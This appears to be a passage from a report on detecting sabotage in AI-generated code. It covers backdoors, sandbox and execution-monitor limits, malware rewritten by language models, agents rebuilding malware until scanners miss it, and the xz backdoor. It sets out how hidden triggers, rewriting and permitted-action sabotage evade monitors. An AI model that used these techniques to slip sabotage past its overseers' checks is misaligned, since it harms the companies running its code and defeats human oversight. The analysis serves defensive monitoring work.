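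Rewriting can defeat checks of this type. Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, of a backdoored formula that has two equivalent forms. In one form, part of the formula activates only on extremely rare inputs, including the trigger, so a defender could look for that rare activation. In the other form, every part receives each pattern of inputs fairly often, and nothing looks unusual when the trigger arrives. A defender might therefore have to rewrite the formula before checking it, as a normaliser does.

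An AI system that sabotages code can choose its own trigger, which makes it stronger than the attacker in the game. The impossibility result therefore still applies, but the successful defences may not. However, the impossibility proof relies on iO, which takes far too much computation to use in practice. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, ARC's summary of its own paper, says ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a precise construction inside an AI model, but notes that trained models are already hard to read. It adds that a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily detect the backdoor, so knowing how a function was made might make detection feasible.

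### Refusing unreadable code

A company that receives code from an AI generator can similarly require readable source code. The monitor can then reject an obfuscated program without working out what it does. A 50-gigabyte file in place of a 4-bit circuit would be reason enough to reject it, and much weaker disguises also leave signs. Venkatachalam and Stamp noted that a large number of jumps could itself be a warning of malware. Venkatachalam (2010) observed in *Detecting Undetectable Computer Viruses* that viruses are sometimes easier to detect because they use more obfuscation than they need.

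Under this policy, the monitor accepts a plain program and rejects an equivalent obscure one. This does little harm because an honest generator can rewrite its code plainly and resubmit it.

The main drawback is that some legitimate code is hard to read. Websites often use JavaScript that a tool has compressed, and programmers sometimes write obscure code to make it run faster. The company can ask for the original source of the compressed code, but it may have to make exceptions for the fast code. A saboteur could try to exploit those exceptions. The company also has to decide who must be able to read the code. If only another AI model can follow it, the company is relying on that model's judgement.

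Refusing unreadable code makes elaborate hidden triggers harder to use, because the generator has to give each special case a plausible purpose. It does not prevent harm that is visible in plain code but looks legitimate, such as a clean-up script that deletes records too early.

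## Watching and restricting code while it runs

A monitor can watch a program run without having to understand the program's code. It can run the program in a test environment and decide whether to accept it based on what happens, or it can block certain actions during real use. Testing misses any harm that doesn't occur during the test. Blocking works at any point during use, but only against actions that someone has thought to forbid.

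### What a sandbox records

A sandbox is an isolated environment, often a simulated computer, where a suspicious program can run without damaging anything outside it. A program can do calculations by itself, but it needs the operating system to open a file, start another program or send data over a network. The sandbox records the program's requests to the operating system, called system calls.

Suppose two variants of a program both send the customer database to an outside address, one by copying the records in a loop and the other with a single command. Both have to ask the operating system to open the database and then to send data to that address. A rule that flags this combination will flag both variants, however different their code looks. *Fakeium* (2024), which presents a sandbox for JavaScript, calls the ability to analyse disguised code a major advantage of running programs over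 reading them.

The advantage shrinks if a detector judges a program's general behaviour rather than a particular harmful act. In *What Malware Actually Does*, Andam, Grant and Kaabouch (2026) trained a detector on 55 statistics from sandbox recordings. The most informative statistic was the number of calls a program made to Windows functions. Two variants can do the same damage with different numbers of calls, so a detector like this may still classify them differently.

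### The Sunday test

A sandbox shows only what a program does during the test. Ször and Ferrie asked their readers to imagine testing a virus detector on a Sunday, using a few thousand samples that replicate only from Monday to Friday. The detector runs each sample in an emulator, correctly finds no replication, and may pass them all, although the same test on Monday would have shown them replicating.

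Testing on every day of the week would solve this problem, but some conditions are much rarer. *Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) mentions the Michelangelo virus, which did its damage only on 6 March. A test on a random day would have about a 1 in 365 chance of catching that damage. Other viruses activate only when their environment meets some condition, such as having a working internet connection. Ször and Ferrie concluded that some viruses would evade detection in every emulated environment, however good, and that scanners would need detection methods written specifically for them.

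Waiting for a condition isn't suspicious in itself. *Fakeium* points out that some browser extensions do nothing until the user accepts a privacy policy.

### How much of a program runs in a test

Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues (2021), in *Does Every Second Count?*, tested 100,000 malware samples in a sandbox and found that generally between 10% and 40% of each program's code ran. The recordings contain no information about what the rest would have done. It may have been mostly harmless, so the sandbox didn't necessarily miss 60% to 90% of the harmful behaviour.

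Longer tests would not have helped much, because 98% of the code that ran at any point had run within the first two minutes. Küchler and colleagues also sent a harmless test program to security companies to measure how long their sandboxes ran it. The 32 sandboxes that ran the program typically did so for between 30 seconds and 4 minutes, which seems reasonable given these results. But some kinds of behaviour take longer to appear. In an earlier study cited by Küchler and colleagues, samples ran for up to an hour, and only 23.6% of the network addresses they contacted appeared in the first five minutes.

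Many samples do almost nothing in a sandbox. Andam and colleagues ran 6,835 malicious programs from 37 families and kept only those that called at least two different Windows functions. That left 1,793 programs, or 26%. The share varied greatly between families:

| Family | Samples run | Samples with enough activity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vidar | 65 | 61 | 94% |
| XWorm | 76 | 51 | 67% |
| AsyncRAT | 244 | 91 | 37% |
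| Phorpiex | 200 | 0 | 0% |

The Phorpiex samples checked their environment briefly and quit within seconds. In the final test, which included only programs that had shown enough activity, the detector caught 264 of 269 malicious programs, or 98%. If the excluded malicious programs count as missed, the catch rate is closer to 26%. The detector also flagged 16 of 109 harmless programs. At that rate, a company with 100,000 code changes, nearly all of them harmless, would get almost 15,000 false alarms.

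*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) found an even larger gap for skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. A search of the text of 98,380 skills produced 4,287 suspects, and the researchers confirmed 157 as malicious after a 60-second sandbox test and a manual review. Two researchers then read 413 of the remaining suspects and judged 93.2% to be malware whose trigger had not occurred during the test. If they were right, and the other suspects were similar, the sandbox had exposed only about 4% of the malicious skills. This estimate depends heavily on their judgement, because nobody had seen the unconfirmed skills do anything harmful.

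### Making the other branches run

Moser and colleagues built a system to find out what a program would do under other conditions. The system marks each value that the program reads from its surroundings, such as the date or whether a file exists, and follows it through the program. When the program makes a decision based on a marked value, the system saves a snapshot. Later it returns to the snapshot, changes the value so that the decision goes the other way, and lets the program continue.

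For example, suppose a program reads a whole number and prints a message only if the number is above 0 and below 2. In the first run the number is 2, so the program prints nothing. The system returns to the second check and looks for a number that passes both checks. It finds 1 and replaces every copy of the old number in memory, and the program prints the message. The system then returns to the first check and tries a number that isn't above 0. The final report shows the hidden behaviour and the input that produces it.

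Moser and colleagues tested this on 308 malicious programs from 92 families. Of these, 229 read at least one of the inputs that the system tracked, and 172 used such an input to make a decision. In 151 programs, about half of the total, exploring the alternatives increased the amount of code that ran by more than 10% compared with a single run. In 43 of those, the amount more than tripled. For one worm, the increase was over 3,400%, because it did its damage only if its file had a certain name.

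The method has trouble with many conditions. Thirty independent yes-or-no decisions produce about a billion paths. Moser and colleagues allowed each program 100 seconds in total, and 42% still had unexplored paths at the end. Finding an input that satisfies several conditions at once can also be very hard, because this is essentially the satisfiability problem. Küchler and colleagues considered such techniques too slow for services that analyse many samples.

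A newer system, *PyFEX* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), avoids the search for suitable inputs by forcing a Python program to take both branches at each decision, even if no input would lead there. If an operation fails, for instance because a server no longer exists, PyFEX supplies a made-up result and continues. It also calls functions that the program defined but never used. To limit the number of paths, it merges them where branches meet, which cut the average number of processes it started per package from 955 to 44.

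The detector built on PyFEX caught 99.9% of 2,961 malicious Python packages. An ordinary sandbox, with the language model GPT-5 judging its recordings, caught 45.2%. The test included an equal number of harmless packages, and the sandbox flagged those about as often as the malicious ones. The PyFEX detector used a weaker language model, GPT-4.1-mini, so its advantage probably came from better recordings.

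The 99.9% figure may be slightly too high. Wang and colleagues reviewed their own detector's failures on the original collection and removed 112 packages that turned out to be harmless. The collection's maintainers agreed with the corrections, but correcting errors found by reviewing a detector's failures tends to raise that detector's score.

About 19% of the malicious packages contained harmful code that ran only when another program called a particular function. Much AI-written code also consists of functions for other programs to call, and installing or starting the software may not run those functions.

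A company can also measure which lines its own tests run and ask for an explanation of any they skip. But running a line once doesn't show that it is right for every input. A summing function that is wrong for a single number may have no unused lines, so forced execution wouldn't expose the error either.

### Stopping a program before it breaks a rule

A monitor that runs alongside a program during real use doesn't have to predict which code paths will run. Code that never runs does no harm, and the monitor can observe any code that does.

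In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce. An execution monitor, in Schneider's definition, watches the steps of a program and stops it when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls work in this way, and so do the parts of an operating system that control access to files. The monitor knows what the program has done so far, but not what it will do later or would have done with other inputs. A rule must therefore meet three conditions:

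- It judges each run separately, without comparing it to other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens afterwards can put it right.
- Every violation becomes visible after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet all three are called safety properties. They require that some bad thing never happens, for example that a program never opens a certain file. Schneider proved that an execution monitor cannot exactly enforce any other kind of rule.

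The policy "Publish the same output whatever the secret is" fails the first condition, because checking it requires knowing what the program would have published with a different secret. "Eventually answer every request" fails the third, because an unanswered request could always be answered later. A similar limit applies to a shop's program that must deliver what customers have paid for. After a payment, a monitor can block every action except delivery, but it can't make the program deliver.

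Adding a deadline to a requirement to act, as with the three o'clock backup from earlier, makes it a safety property, but the monitor still can't enforce it. Stopping the program at 2:59 won't produce the backup, and the monitor can't stop time from passing, so it can only raise an alarm.

### No message after the secrets file is read

One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. Applied to a file of passwords, the rule is "send no network message after reading the secrets file". The monitor needs only two states:

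| State | Program is about to read the secrets file | Program is about to send a message | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet read | Allow, and switch to "already read" | Allow | Allow |
| Already read | Allow | Stop the program | Allow |

Suppose a program sends a greeting, reads the secrets file, does a calculation and tries to send the result. The monitor allows the greeting, switches to its "already read" state when the program reads the file, ignores the calculation, and stops the program before it can send the result.

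The rule holds for every form of the program and every input. When the program reads the file, the monitor switches to "already read" and can never switch back. If the program later tries to send a message, the monitor is still in that state and stops the program before the message goes out. This proof doesn't depend on how the program is written, so it also covers programs that nobody has seen before.

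This is consistent with Rice's theorem, because the monitor waits until the program is about to break the rule instead of predicting whether it would do so on some input.

The rule can still affect equivalent programs differently. Suppose two variants produce the same report and send a message that they have started. One sends the message before it reads the secrets file, and the other sends it afterwards. The monitor lets the first finish and stops the second, although neither leaks anything. So rewriting can change whether the monitor stops a program, but it can't produce a program that breaks the rule. An honest generator can avoid such stops by putting messages at the start of its programs.

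The proof assumes that the monitor can stop the program, and that the program cannot change the monitor's state or hide steps from it. The monitor must also recognise every way of reading the file and every way of sending a message. Schneider warned that some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". For example, the program could obey the rule but still leak the secret by leaving it somewhere for another program to send.

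The monitor may also need to remember its state after the program ends. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, the two researchers judged that 1.9% of the skills they read stored something harmful in one session and ran it in a later one. A monitor that resets to "not yet read" at the start of each session would allow a program to read the secrets in one session and send them in the next.

### What checking, monitoring and rewriting can each enforce

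*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares execution monitors with two other methods. Static analysis examines a program before it runs and either accepts or rejects it. Program rewriting changes the program before it runs so that it can't break the rule being enforced.

| Rule | Static analysis | Execution monitor | Program rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
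| The program ends within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The program never writes to the disk's boot sector | No | Yes | Yes |
| The program behaves as if a certain secret file did not exist | No | No | Yes |

A program can read at most 100 symbols of input in 100 steps, so static analysis can check whether it always ends within that limit by trying every possible input of up to 100 symbols. An execution monitor can run the same analysis when the program loads, and a rewriter can run it and replace any program that fails with a harmless one.

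The boot sector is the part of a disk that a computer reads first when it starts. A monitor can detect a program's attempt to write there when it happens. No static analysis can always tell in advance whether a program will ever do this, because that would require solving the halting problem, which is impossible. A static analysis could enforce a stricter rule instead, but it would then reject some harmless programs.

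A monitor can't enforce the rule about the secret file because the rule compares two runs, one with the file and one without. Running both versions side by side doesn't help, since they may reach the same result by different steps and there is no way to know how long the monitor should wait for them to agree. A rewriter can enforce the rule by changing the program so that every list of files it receives leaves out the secret one. This prevents the program from reacting to the file and changes nothing if the program would have ignored it anyway, so the rewriter can make the change without checking which is the case.

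Hamlen and colleagues require a rewriter to produce a program that always obeys the rule and, if the original program already obeyed it, is equivalent to the original. They leave open what counts as equivalent, except that the definition must not treat an acceptable run and an unacceptable one as the same. If the definition ignored network messages, for example, a rewriter could delete all of them and the new program would still count as equivalent.

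The comparison also showed that Schneider's conditions counted some rules as enforceable that monitors can't enforce. Suppose a program promises never to use a device again, so that the operating system can give the device to another program. The monitor has to accept or reject the promise, but it can't determine whether the program will keep it. If it waits until the program breaks the promise, it is too late to prevent the violation, and the other program may already be using the device. Hamlen and colleagues argue that a monitor can enforce a rule only if a rewriter could also enforce it.

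These results cover what is possible in principle, regardless of how long it takes. For example, trying every 100-symbol input for the 100-step rule could take trillions of years. Hamlen and colleagues left practical speed to later work.

### Sabotage made only of permitted actions

The most serious weakness of enforcement is that sabotage may not involve any forbidden action. The clean-up script from earlier deletes records after twenty days instead of thirty, but it is allowed to delete records. A program that calculates prices is allowed to write them to a file, even if they are wrong. The two-state monitor would let both run to the end.

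A monitor can still catch a wrong result if someone has specified the right result as a rule. Schneider gives the example of a variable that must always equal the sum of all its earlier values. This is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by keeping its own total. Similarly, a monitor could enforce the rule "delete no record less than thirty days old" against every variant of the clean-up script, provided the script can't change the dates. So the monitor is capable enough, and the difficulty is in writing the specification.

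The specification can be easy or hard to write. A monitor can easily check that a list is in alphabetical order and contains the same names as before, no matter how the program sorted them. To check a complicated price, the monitor may have to calculate the price itself, which requires a second program. If the same AI system writes both programs, they may contain the same error. For a program that ranks job applicants, there may be no agreed correct answer to compare with.

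I think the objection is decisive against using enforcement as the only defence, but it doesn't make enforcement useless.

Restricting code while it runs can still limit the damage. Schneider cites an old principle of computer security, least privilege, under which each program gets only the access it needs for its task. Suppose the clean-up script can delete at most a thousand records a day from a single table and can't touch the backups. It may still delete records too early, but the owner can restore them once someone notices.

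Watching a program in real use can also reveal side effects that no rule covers, such as the slow logins that led to the discovery of the xz backdoor.

### The costs, and the limits of coding-agent sandboxes

How much an execution monitor slows a program down depends on what it has to check. Schneider noted that checking every machine instruction could slow it down a lot, whereas checking file access adds little delay because the operating system already handles each request. A monitor can also skip any step that wouldn't change its state. The two-state monitor only has to check for reads of the secrets file until the first one happens, and only for messages after that. A tool can also insert the checks into the program itself and simplify them there, as in a prototype by Schneider and a colleague, but the owner then has to trust that tool.

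Stopping a program partway through can cause damage. If a monitor stops a program that has moved half of a company's records to a new database, both databases may be unusable. Hamlen and colleagues point out that the monitor may have to undo a partly completed computation, whereas static analysis finds the problem before the program starts.

The biggest drawback of a rule is often the useful behaviour it prevents. Programs usually read a password to log in to something, and under the two-state rule they could no longer do so over a network. The rule blocks every later message because the monitor can't detect which ones contain the secret. Schneider observed that a stricter rule always gives at least as much protection, up to a rule that forbids every run. The owner could instead allow messages to a short list of approved addresses. Most programs would then work again, but a saboteur could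 try to leak the secret through one of those addresses.

Designers of sandboxes for AI coding agents face the same choice. Sandboxes commonly restrict which files an agent can change and which network addresses it can reach. Both restrictions are safety properties, so they hold no matter what code the agent writes and runs inside the sandbox. If the sandbox blocks the network completely, the agent can't send secrets out, but it also can't download the software packages that many programming tasks need.

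These restrictions apply to the agent while it works, but they don't automatically apply to the code it produces. Once a company accepts that code, the code runs with whatever permissions the company's systems give it. It may then be able to reach a customer database that the agent could not reach from its sandbox.

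## Malware rewritten by language models in 2025 and 2026

Metamorphic viruses stayed rare partly because good rewriting engines were hard to write. Language models remove that obstacle, since an attacker can ask one to rewrite a program. If this had defeated malware detection, the effects should be visible in real attacks by now. Most of the evidence comes from security and AI companies, which see attacks first-hand but also have products to sell.

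### Google's five malware families

In November 2025, Google announced that it had found malware that uses language models while it runs. Of the five families listed in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), only PromptFlux rewrites its own code, although Geller (2025), in *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive*, reported that Google had discovered at least five that "use AI to reinvent themselves".

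| Family | What it uses a language model for | Status according to Google |
|---|---|---|
| PromptFlux | Rewriting its own source code | Experimental |
| PromptLock | Writing scripts that find, steal and encrypt files | Experimental |
| PromptSteal | Writing Windows commands that collect documents and system information | Used in attacks |
| QuietVault | Searching an infected computer for more secrets to steal | Used in attacks |
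| FruitShell | Nothing, but it contains text meant to get past AI-based security tools | Used in attacks |

One version of the PromptFlux malware sent Google's Gemini model a request every hour to rewrite the malware's entire source code. About 90% of the Simile virus was code for rewriting itself, whereas PromptFlux needs only a prompt and a Gemini API key. But this makes it dependent on Google, which disabled the assets connected with the malware. Every rewrite must also keep the key, which might give a scanner something constant to look for.

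PromptFlux was unfinished when Google examined it. In at least one version, its author had switched off the function that updates the program, and Google concluded that the malware could not yet compromise a victim's computer or network. Tony Gee, a security expert, told Assured Intelligence (2025) that Gemini didn't know how to evade antivirus software, so PromptFlux "doesn't work". The older Gemini model that PromptFlux called may have lacked that ability, but models have improved a great deal since.

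PromptLock was a research prototype developed at NYU, and the security firm ESET at first mistook it for an active threat, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*.

APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used PromptSteal against Ukraine. It was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation. The commands the model returns can differ between runs, but the prompts that produce them are fixed text inside the program. A signature for that text would match the program regardless of the model's answers, although later samples added some obfuscation.

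Assured Intelligence also reported that more than a third of the leading scanners on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, detected PromptLock, and more than half detected QuietVault. Martin Kraemer of the security company KnowBe4 found this reassuring, but a large share of the scanners missed them. Rewriting can't explain those misses, because neither program rewrites itself.

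Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) listed four malware families with AI-assisted disguises and described such work as often experimental. Two of them, Canfail and Longstream, had been used in attacks on Ukrainian organisations. Both hide their harmful code among filler written by a language model. Longstream contains 32 checks of whether the computer is on daylight saving time, and comments in Canfail's source label the unused blocks of code. This filler is closer to the padding in the Apparition virus than to a real rewrite, and a normaliser that removes unused code would delete much of it.

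### New variants for less than a dollar

In *The Infinite Mutation Engine*, Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 200 working versions of a data-stealing script. Each version cost $0.41, or $0.73 when they told the model to avoid its earlier solutions. Grouping versions by similar structure largely failed for three of the script's four parts, but for two parts a single signature caught every version, and no part needed more than three signatures.

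The experiment specified how the malware's parts must fit together, so the versions shared some text, and the signatures matched that text. Other malware might not share similar text, so the price of producing a new version is the more general finding. Ször and Ferrie estimated that writing a new polymorphic virus took weeks or months. If an attacker can afford a new version for every victim, a signature taken from one victim's computer may not match the version on another's.

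### Twelve of 405 samples on customers' computers

In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried to measure how much AI-linked malware reaches its targets. It collected 405 files from VirusTotal, published research and its own sandbox service, and found 12 of them (3%) in records from customers' computers.

The collection was deliberately broad and included programs that call a language model, programs that a model had helped to write, and ordinary cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in their filenames. The largest group of files never found on a customer's computer was code published to demonstrate a technique. Some of the ransomware among these files demanded payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can recover the money. Other files in this set were samples that companies had uploaded to test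 their own defences, or conventional malware posing as AI software.

The 12 files that did turn up had quite different connections with AI:

| Malware | Files | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| FunkSec, ransomware | 8 | Probably written partly with a language model |
| Recipe Lister, a fake recipe finder | 1 | AI-themed disguise |
| Oyster, which gives attackers remote access | 1 | Installer apparently written with AI tools |
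| Rhadamanthys, which steals information | 1 | Delivered by an attack that used AI |
| A fake component of the antivirus product 360 Total Security | 1 | Delivered alongside AI-themed lures |

Unit 42's text mentions seven FunkSec variants, but its list has eight, which is also the number needed to make 12.

Unit 42 doesn't describe any of the 12 as rewriting itself. FunkSec comes closest, because its developer produced these builds within six days in January 2025, and Unit 42 took that speed as a sign of AI assistance. But the builds shared a codebase and disabled Windows' built-in antivirus program in similar ways, so they were hardly independent rewrites.

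Unit 42 says the company's products stopped all 12 with methods that also work on conventional malware, such as sandbox tests. It argues that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes". This is a good argument for behavioural detection, since ransomware has to encrypt files no matter how its author wrote it.

The evidence for behavioral detection is weaker than it appears. Recipe Lister, which reached more than 50 organisations, carried a publisher's certificate that made it look legitimate and at first kept scanners from flagging it. Unit 42 credits "behavioral analytics" with spotting the file, but the two warning signs it names are an uncommon publisher and contents that looked compressed or encrypted. Both are properties of the file rather than its behavior, much like the unusual memory gap that gave away some copies of Zmist, although the final verdict did come from a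 sandbox, which observes a file as it runs.

Palo Alto Networks sells the sandbox and security software that the analysis praises, and it recommends its products at the beginning and end of the analysis. It therefore has an interest in finding that existing products are good enough.

The search method is a bigger problem. Unit 42 started from a list of file hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from all the bytes in a file, so changing one byte produces a different hash. If an attacker had sent each victim a newly rewritten copy, a search for the original's hash would have found none of them. The count of 12 could therefore leave out the malware most relevant to this report.

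The records from customers' computers also end in June 2025, five months before Google's announcement. Any file that first appeared after June would count as never having reached a customer.

### Malware rebuilt until nothing flags it

The strongest evidence against signature-based detection comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic could observe one group of attackers because they were using its Claude models. It linked them to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group, and identified more than 20 targets, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

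The group's AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected, and the group then prepared it for live operations. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* repeats this account but doesn't verify it, so Anthropic is still the only first-hand source.

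In the past, a new detection signature forced attackers to spend time and money on new tools. Anthropic argues that AI has shifted this burden to defenders, because attackers can now, "at least in theory", evade detections faster than defenders can develop them. Anthropic doesn't name the products that the group evaded, say how often the rebuilding succeeded, or distinguish signature-based from behavioural detection. It also notes that these cases are not typical misuse.

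Some of the group's malware blocked security updates, including new signatures, on victims' computers. The attackers apparently still expected new signatures to detect their malware eventually.

Attackers who can test malware against a scanner in advance can keep rewriting it until a version gets through. If each version had an independent 1% chance of evading the scanner, an attacker would need 100 attempts on average, which would cost $73 at the higher price in Hortea and colleagues' experiment. Against a detector that judged only behaviour, further rewriting wouldn't help, and the attacker would have to change what the malware does. Real behavioural detectors fall short of this ideal, for example when they rely on the number of system calls.

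A monitor for AI-written code has the same weakness if the generator learns which of its changes passed.

SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a much cruder case, which the security company Huntress investigated. On 3 June, an intruder used an AI-written script to list the users and computers on an organisation's network. The script was titled "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED" and still contained a placeholder for the server's name.

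SC Media concludes that signatures are ineffective against a one-off script like this and that defenders need to look for malicious actions instead. The first point is largely right, because nobody had an earlier copy to take a signature from. But behaviour alone may not be enough to identify an attack either, since network administrators also list users and computers. The intruder had logged in with stolen credentials and moved data out of the network with legitimate cloud tools. A detector would have to flag the combination of these ordinary actions as suspicious. Huntress, like Palo Alto Networks, sells detection.

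### Why caught samples don't reveal the misses

These reports cover only malware that somebody noticed. A detector's catch rate is the share of harmful files it catches. Calculating it requires the number of files missed as well as the number caught, but field data usually include only the number caught. Unit 42's 12 detections would mean a catch rate of 100% if the company's products missed no other AI-linked files, 50% if they missed 12, and 1% if they missed 1,188.

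Twelve detections would prove little even if the files were a random sample. A product that misses one file in five has about a 7% chance of catching 12 in a row. Eight of the 12 files were builds of the same ransomware, so the result is closer to five separate tests than to 12. A product with that miss rate would pass five tests about a third of the time.

AI companies can see some activity that never shows up on a customer's computer. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The users of about 560 of these accounts (67.3%) had used AI to make attack tools such as malware, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary of the findings by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. That is far more than 12, though many of these people may never have produced anything that worked or sent it to a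 victim. This count is also incomplete, because it leaves out accounts Anthropic failed to notice.

The field data show that a signature for one known file gives little protection against a fresh rewrite. Signatures can still catch some malware, because attackers reuse code and leave fixed text in it. The evidence for behavioural detection is encouraging but weak. None of these reports shows that rewriting alone defeated it, but most of the praise for it comes from companies that sell it, and nobody has measured how much it missed.

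A company that monitors its own AI generator can measure more directly how often the monitor misses rewritten sabotage. It can add known sabotage to a test copy of its codebase, have the generator rewrite that sabotage in many ways, and count the versions the monitor misses. The result would hold only for the kinds of sabotage tested.

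## The xz backdoor and what gave it away

In March 2024, the software developer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor in xz, a compression library used by nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). The attacker wrote it for this one project, so scanners had no sample to compare it with. It also came from one of the project's maintainers, much as sabotage by an AI generator would come from a system a company already trusted with its code.

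The backdoor targeted sshd, a program that handles remote logins. Normally sshd doesn't use xz, but Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and some other versions of Linux had modified it to work with systemd, a component that uses xz. On those systems, the attacker could run any command without logging in.

### Two years of useful work

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how the attacker got access. Someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless first patch on 29 October 2021 and kept contributing. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, described xz as "an unpaid hobby project". In 2022, other correspondents, probably fake identities, complained about slow progress and urged Collin to hand over control.

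Tan could add code directly to the repository by 30 December 2022 and began publishing releases in March 2023. The backdoor was in version 5.6.0, released on 24 February 2024, and version 5.6.1, released on 9 March. When 5.6.0 came out, Tan had been contributing for about 28 months and had had direct access for about 14. A reviewer judging by track record would have had more reason to trust Tan then than at any earlier time.

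### Half a second per login

In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) wrote that he had noticed "a few odd symptoms" over several weeks on computers running Debian's development version. He was not looking for a backdoor, but remote logins used a lot of processor time, and Valgrind, a tool that checks programs for memory errors, reported problems.

He timed a login attempt with a username that didn't exist. It took 0.299 seconds before the backdoored library was installed and 0.807 seconds afterwards. The server refused both attempts with the same message, so the two versions would have passed as equivalent in a test that checked only the server's response. The client program used the same processor time in both cases, which suggests the delay arose on the server. Even starting sshd with its help option took about 0.5 seconds with the backdoor active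 and about 0.01 seconds without it.

Freund then recorded which instructions ran in each case and looked for the point where the recordings diverged, which led him to the harmful code. At first he thought someone had tampered with Debian's copy, but the backdoor was in the original release. Most of the delay came from the backdoor's slow search through tables in memory when sshd started.

Extra work takes time even when the code that does it is disguised, so a delay can be evidence of hidden behaviour. But a delay doesn't show what the extra work is for, and updates often slow programs down for harmless reasons, so Freund still had to investigate to find the cause.

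### What each kind of monitor could have seen

The attacker hid most of the backdoor in the public repository, scrambled and stored in files that looked like test data. The part that activated it was only in the released package, which Linux distributors used to build their own versions.

Malware scanners had no known signature to match against the backdoor. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* cites an analysis by the security company Kaspersky, which concluded that the backdoor was hard to detect with traditional malware scanning because it was part of the build process. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) points out that the attacker was a trusted publisher who signed with a genuine key, so checking the release's digital signature wouldn't have helped. After Freund found the backdoor, a colleague on the mailing list could write a script to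 detect affected systems. But version 5.6.1 disguised the code more heavily than 5.6.0 had, so a malware signature taken from the first version might have missed the second.

A reviewer who read every change in the repository would not have seen the activating part. The data files were visible but unreadable, and a compression library needs strange and damaged files for its tests. The project's documentation had long said that many of these files were made by hand and had no source code beyond the files themselves. A company that refuses unreadable code would probably have made an exception for them. One clue was that no test in version 5.6.0 used the new files. But The Intercept (2024) reported that Tan could add code without anyone else's approval.

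Tan also seems to have committed sabotage in plain view. A typo in a setup check made xz always treat Landlock, a Linux security feature, as unavailable. The records list Collin as the person who added this change to the repository, and he may have missed the typo. On its own, the typo would have passed for an honest mistake.

Comparing the package with the repository would have revealed the extra file that activated the backdoor. But such packages routinely include generated files that the repository lacks, so an extra file isn't suspicious in itself. The file that activated the backdoor was an altered copy of a standard file. To catch it, a monitor would have had to compare each extra file with its standard version or regenerate the package from the repository.

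A performance test that compared login times before and after the update could have caught the backdoor, because a half-second delay is easy to detect when a login attempt normally takes 0.3 seconds. A speed test of xz alone would probably have found nothing, because the backdoor was active only inside sshd. It also stayed inactive under some debugging tools, so even a test of sshd could have missed it, just as sandboxes miss behaviour they don't trigger.

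### The alarm that Tan explained away

One monitor, Valgrind, did raise an alarm: from 4 March, it reported errors on Red Hat's versions of Linux in the function through which the backdoor started. On 8 March, Tan published a supposed fix, which *Timeline of the xz open source attack* calls a misdirection, "but an effective one". The next day, Tan made the real fix by replacing the disguised data files, and claimed that the new ones would be easier to reproduce. Users of another system, Gentoo, had reported crashes that apparently came from a genuine bug in a related feature, which probably made Tan's explanations easier to believe.

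Valgrind had therefore flagged the right function 24 days before Freund reported the backdoor, but Tan, who had caused the alarm, was also the one who dealt with it. A year earlier, Tan had also arranged to receive the bug reports from Google's automated testing service. A company takes the same risk if it lets an AI generator explain the alarms about code the generator wrote and nobody else checks the explanation.

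### Flawed patches sent to Linux

The xz case is poor evidence about how well human reviewers detect sabotage, because Tan needed no approval. In 2020, Wu and Lu at the University of Minnesota tried to test this on the kernel, or core, of Linux. They argued in *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software* that an attacker could add dangerous bugs through small patches that seem to fix something.

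The researchers sent only five patches, from two anonymous accounts. IEEE S&P (2021), the security conference that had accepted the paper, examined them. One was unrelated and sent by accident. Another was valid, and the maintainers accepted it. The other three contained bugs, and the maintainers accepted none of them, although not always because of the bugs. The conference's programme committee concluded that the experiment did not convincingly support the paper's main claims and that the paper sometimes described it misleadingly.

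Three rejections don't prove that review works, either. The software engineering research blog Shape of Code (2021) noted that three patches are too few for meaningful statistics. A review process that let half of all bad patches through would still reject three in a row one time in eight.

Wu and Lu's figures on past bugs are more informative. They looked at patches from 2015 to 2020 that introduced one type of memory bug, and compared the number that maintainers caught in review with the number that got into Linux and came to light later. Maintainers caught 56.6% in the baseline group, but only 19.4% in the hardest category. Wu and Lu treat these rates as upper limits because some missed bugs are still undiscovered. Catches may also be undercounted, if maintainers rejected some patches without recording the bug. These bugs appear to have been accidents, whereas a saboteur could choose the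 kinds that reviewers tend to miss.

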